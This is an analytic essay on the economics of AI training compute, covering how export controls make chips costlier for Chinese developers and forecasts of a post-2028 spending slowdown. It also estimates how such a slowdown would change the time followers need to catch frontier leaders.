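American export controls raise the price of compute for some developers. From early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $18 billion on the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. By Epoch's figures, less than $6 billion would have bought the same peak performance in H100s.

The H20's disadvantage grew as Nvidia released better chips. In early 2024, an H100 gave 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H20. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's best chip, the GB300, gave more than seven times as much. A control that keeps buyers on one chip therefore puts them further behind each year as everyone else's chips improve.

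If an American developer bought only GB200s and a Chinese rival with a tenth of the budget bought only H20s, the American developer would have 55 times as much peak compute. Actual gaps are smaller because Chinese developers have other sources, including older stocks, domestic chips, foreign data centres and smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain, so nobody can confidently calculate the average price Chinese developers pay.

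Older chips also use more electricity for the same compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading clusters' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a developer with chips three years behind in efficiency would need about 2.4 times as much power. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts, several times what any AI developer used in 2025, would be about 2.5 percent of China's average electricity load and 5 percent of America's.

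Nesov's argument about ordinary chips implies that export controls mainly make compute more expensive. The higher price can still keep a developer from reaching the frontier if it also has less money than its competitors. Controls can also limit how many chips a developer can get at any price, in which case a larger budget does not help.

### When spending stops growing

Developers cannot keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated that the computing speed of frontier training systems had grown about 3.55-fold a year since 2022, while their cost had recently grown 2.35-fold a year. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion impossible unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

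Once spending levels off, a training system's compute can grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which Nesov estimated grows 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 27 percent of the earlier pace, or 30 percent using his two-year figures. He expected the slowdown to begin between 2027 and 2029. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

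A reader proposed a milder slowdown. He divided growth into better chips, more chips and a larger share of the world's chips for each run. The share must eventually stop rising, but chip factories could still increase production 1.3-fold a year and chips could improve 1.2-fold. Growth would then be 1.56-fold a year, or a little over a third of the recent pace. He also thought that Nvidia's profit margins would collapse if demand stopped rising. Nesov answered that this would be a one-time cut of at most 60 percent in the cost of a system, and would shorten his 22-year estimate by less than three years. Epoch's newer figure of 49 percent a year also falls between the two forecasts, though it covers only three years.

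Growth in a developer's total compute would slow more gradually than growth in the size of its newest system. Suppose a developer's fleet has been quadrupling each year, and its spending then stays constant while compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. If the developer retires no chips, the new ones add to the old, and the fleet grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. Another reader expected a further delay because developers take time to learn to use larger systems, and thought progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

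#### Money and supply in 2026

Spending kept rising in 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget, and total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. A $140 billion system would cost about a seventh of that. Nesov has since lowered his estimates of training compute for 2026 and 2028, but the new estimates still imply 15-fold growth between those years.

Further increases look harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and that they would then need loans, savings or outside investors to cover the difference. Epoch expects that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require total investment to more than double annually. If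 each dollar bought 49 percent more compute every year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, over 6 percent of the world's present output.

Physical limits could slow growth before a lack of money does. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect power to be the main obstacle, because no industrial site has used so much. However, nine gigawatts is only about 1.5 percent of America's average electricity demand. The difficulty is delivering it to one place, which developers can avoid by spreading a training run over several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5.

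A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, but the supply of processors did not. Such shortages can stop better chips from making compute cheaper for developers. Short-term rental prices rose 40 percent during 2026, even though newer chips gave buyers more performance per dollar.

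Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a developer can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Compute investment of about $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors also have to wait longer to see whether the last project paid off. These delays would push the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch says the effect could be smaller, and xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days.

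So far the largest sites have grown faster than these forecasts suggest. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would have about one million H100-equivalents in June 2027, but Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.5 million by November 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site exceeds that, growth in the record will slow to about 2.2-fold a year between November 2026 and January 2028.

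Epoch AI found slower growth across the industry as a whole, with the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so developers have already begun many of the systems they will use in 2028. If they decided in 2027 to slow their spending, the effect would therefore come mostly after 2028.

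### What a slowdown would do to the gaps

If all developers' compute grew more slowly by the same factor, the ratios between them would not change, but a follower would take much longer to reach the leader's current level. Growing tenfold takes 17 months at the recent rate of fivefold a year and almost seven years at 1.4-fold a year.

Better methods shorten these delays. The table assumes that the follower knows the latest methods and shows how many months it would be behind.

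| Compute gap | Compute 5× a year, methods 3× | Compute 1.4×, methods 3× | Compute 1.4×, methods 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| 10× | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 100× | 20 | 39 | 74 |

The last column may be more realistic than the middle one, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. One reader of Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would halve within two or three years. In the last column, even a threefold gap, which Nesov says doesn't matter, delays a follower by a year and a half.

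Closing the gap is a different matter, because the follower has to increase its compute faster than the leader. If both pay the same prices, gains in compute per dollar cancel out, and the time needed depends on their budgets:

years to close the gap = ln(gap) / ln(follower's yearly budget growth / leader's yearly budget growth)

If a leader triples its budget each year, as OpenAI planned for 2026, a follower with a tenth of the budget must grow its own sixfold each year to catch up in 3.3 years. If the leader's budget stops growing, the follower can catch up in the same time by doubling its budget each year. The follower's total fleet would take longer to catch up, because the leader keeps the chips it has already bought.

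Limits on money and electricity probably affect the leader first, since $10 billion is easier to raise than $100 billion. But if investors stop increasing the leader's budget because returns are disappointing, they may be even less willing to support its rivals. A slowdown helps followers most if the leader runs into a physical limit while AI remains profitable.

A shortage of text would also make the gap matter less. Nesov estimates that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using a very sparse model, would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to repeat them 14 times, but experiments suggest that repetition does little harm only up to about five times. If data needs grow with the square root of compute, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need about 440 trillion tokens and could repeat the same data just four or five times. The leader would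 therefore get less from its extra compute, unless it used that compute for reinforcement learning or other kinds of data.

If growth in training compute slowed, cheaper chips would become more valuable to a developer that had them to itself. Google's estimated 1.8-fold advantage in compute per dollar equals about four months of growth at a fivefold annual rate, but 21 months at a 1.4-fold rate. For a developer limited to H20s, the sevenfold disadvantage against GB300s equals about 15 months of growth at the faster rate and would equal nearly six years at the slower one.
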